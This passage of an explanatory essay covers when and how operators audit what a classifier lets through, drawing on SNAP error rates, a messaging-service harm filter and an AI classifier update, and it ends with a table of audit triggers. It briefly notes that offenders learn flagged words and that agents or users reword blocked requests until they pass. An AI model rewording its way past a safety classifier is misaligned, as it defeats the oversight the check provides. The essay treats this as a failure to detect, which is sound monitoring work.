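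Law can shift some of the loss to whoever controls the checking. Until now, the federal government has paid for SNAP benefits in full, so it has borne most of the cost of states' mistakes. Starting in October 2027, a law passed in 2025 will require states with payment error rates of 6% or more to pay at least 5% of their benefit costs. This could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

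The new charge gives states a strong incentive to check more cases, but that incentive doesn't always match the benefit of checking. Lowering the error rate from 6.1% to 5.9% could save a state a large sum, while lowering it from 5.9% to 4% would save nothing more under this rule. The charge also doesn't account for families who wait longer for food money while a reviewer follows up a false flag. Chohlas-Wood leaves these delays out of his costs and says that trials should measure them.

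Few people would accept a price for a harm such as the abuse of a child, and a service that set one would probably choose it to suit its budget. The rule is still useful without a price, because p × d is the number of misses that a check is expected to find. In the messaging example, 1,000 checks find about 8 misses among the highest-scoring 1% of passes and 0.08 among the rest, so the service can decide to start with the highest-scoring passes.

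An operator can also use its current checking policy to work out what cost it implicitly assigns to a miss. A service that checks only its highest-scoring 1% is acting as if a miss costs between $620 and $61,000. If its managers can't defend that range, they should change the policy.

Reviewers' attention is also limited, and money measures it poorly. A service can't hire trained reviewers quickly, so checking one message often means leaving another unchecked. d may also fall as people check more. Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the classifier's misses among low-scoring passes are about 100 times as rare as the rarest targets in the laboratory experiments. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the break-even for an average pass would rise from $31,000 to about $49,000. Planting known harmful messages among the passes would show whether d was falling.

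### Should there be a fixed minimum?

Some safety rules require a minimum number of checks whatever the expected return, as SNAP does with its random reviews. The best argument for a minimum is that an operator needs p to calculate the value of checking but can learn p only by checking. An operator under pressure to save money can assume that p is low, and if nobody checks the passes, nobody will find out if that assumption is wrong. A minimum also protects people whose cases the classifier scores inaccurately, such as speakers of a language it handles poorly, because a policy of checking only high-scoring passes might never reach them.

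The objection to requiring a minimum number of random checks on low-scoring passes is that it takes effort away from riskier cases, which can substantially reduce the number of misses found. Suppose the messaging service can make 9,892 checks a month, exactly enough for its highest-scoring 1% of passes, and finds about 80 misses that way. If a rule makes it spend 1,000 of those checks on random low-scoring passes, it will lose about 8 of the 80 misses and find, on average, fewer than 0.1 misses among the random passes.

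The first month of checking also reveals little. If checkers find no misses in a sample of 1,000 low-scoring passes, there could still be up to about 3,700 misses among all the low-scoring passes that month, allowing for those the checkers overlook. After a year of samples with no misses found, that limit would fall to about 300 a month. Whether this knowledge is worth some 97 known misses a year depends on how bad the classifier could plausibly be. It probably is for a classifier that nobody has ever audited.

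Random checks and checks on suspicious cases are both useful, and the size of the minimum for random checks matters more than whether to have one. How precisely a random sample measures the share of passed cases that are misses depends mainly on the number of cases checked, not the percentage. A rule to check 1% of passes would require a million checks at a service with 100 million passes, but only 100 at one with 10,000, which is too few to learn much. It is better to base the number of checks on the precision the operator needs, and to add reviewers where possible so that random checks don't replace checks on suspicious cases.

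### When an error rate expires

A year of clean samples is useful only if the classifier and the messages stayed much the same. An error rate describes one version of a classifier, at one threshold, on messages from one period. When any of these changes, the operator may need to measure the error rate again.

A new version of a classifier can be better on average and still miss cases that the old one caught, as happened when Anthropic improved auto mode's classifier. An operator can run both versions on the same cases and have people check the ones where the versions disagree. This takes little work and can find new misses, but it can't find misses that both versions share.

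A new population changes the base rate and often the classifier's recall. Among messages from reported accounts, 1 in 46 that the classifier passes is a miss even if recall is unchanged, so checking is worthwhile once a miss costs more than about $285, rather than $31,000. The same population can also change over time. Payment error rates in SNAP rose sharply just after the pandemic and are still generally above their earlier level, so a state that relied on an old measurement would have done far too little checking.

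Changing a threshold changes the error rates immediately, but the operator may already have the data to calculate the new rates. In the earlier example, misses rose from 200 to 500 when the service raised its threshold. The 300 new misses are messages that the classifier would have flagged before, and reviewers had already been labelling such messages. The service could have used those labels to predict the increase and to calculate that the break-even for checking an average pass would fall to about $12,500. When a service lowers a threshold, reviewers receive messages they would not have seen before, and they will learn how many are harmful from their first reviews.

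Adaptation is hard to notice because, from the flags alone, it looks the same as a real decline in harm. Offenders learn which words get flagged and stop using them, so correct flags fall while misses rise. Agents and their users can also adapt without bad intent, by rewording a blocked request until it goes through.

The people who do the checking also change. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the design in which people see the AI's estimate, accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 73.5% in the first stage. The task and the AI were the same, but the participants were different and each judged more statements. An operator that measured its reviewers' d last year should measure it again.

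These are the events that should lead to a new audit:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version, or new instructions for the same model | Test it on planted cases before release, check disagreements with the old version, then audit its passes |
| New product, language, camera position or group of users | Audit the new group separately |
| New threshold | Recalculate from labelled cases near it, and audit if there are none |
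| Sudden change in the number of flags, their precision or the spread of scores | Audit passes to find out whether harm or recall has changed |
| A serious miss comes to light | Search for similar passes, and add new examples to the planted cases |
| None of these, but the last audit is old | Audit a random sample anyway |

The last row is there because people may adapt to the classifier without setting off any of the other triggers. How long an operator can wait between audits depends on how quickly people could learn to get past the classifier and how much harm they could do in the meantime. A breast-screening programme has no opponent who studies its software, so a yearly audit may be enough between software updates. A messaging service whose users can test the classifier every day should continuously sample the messages it passes.
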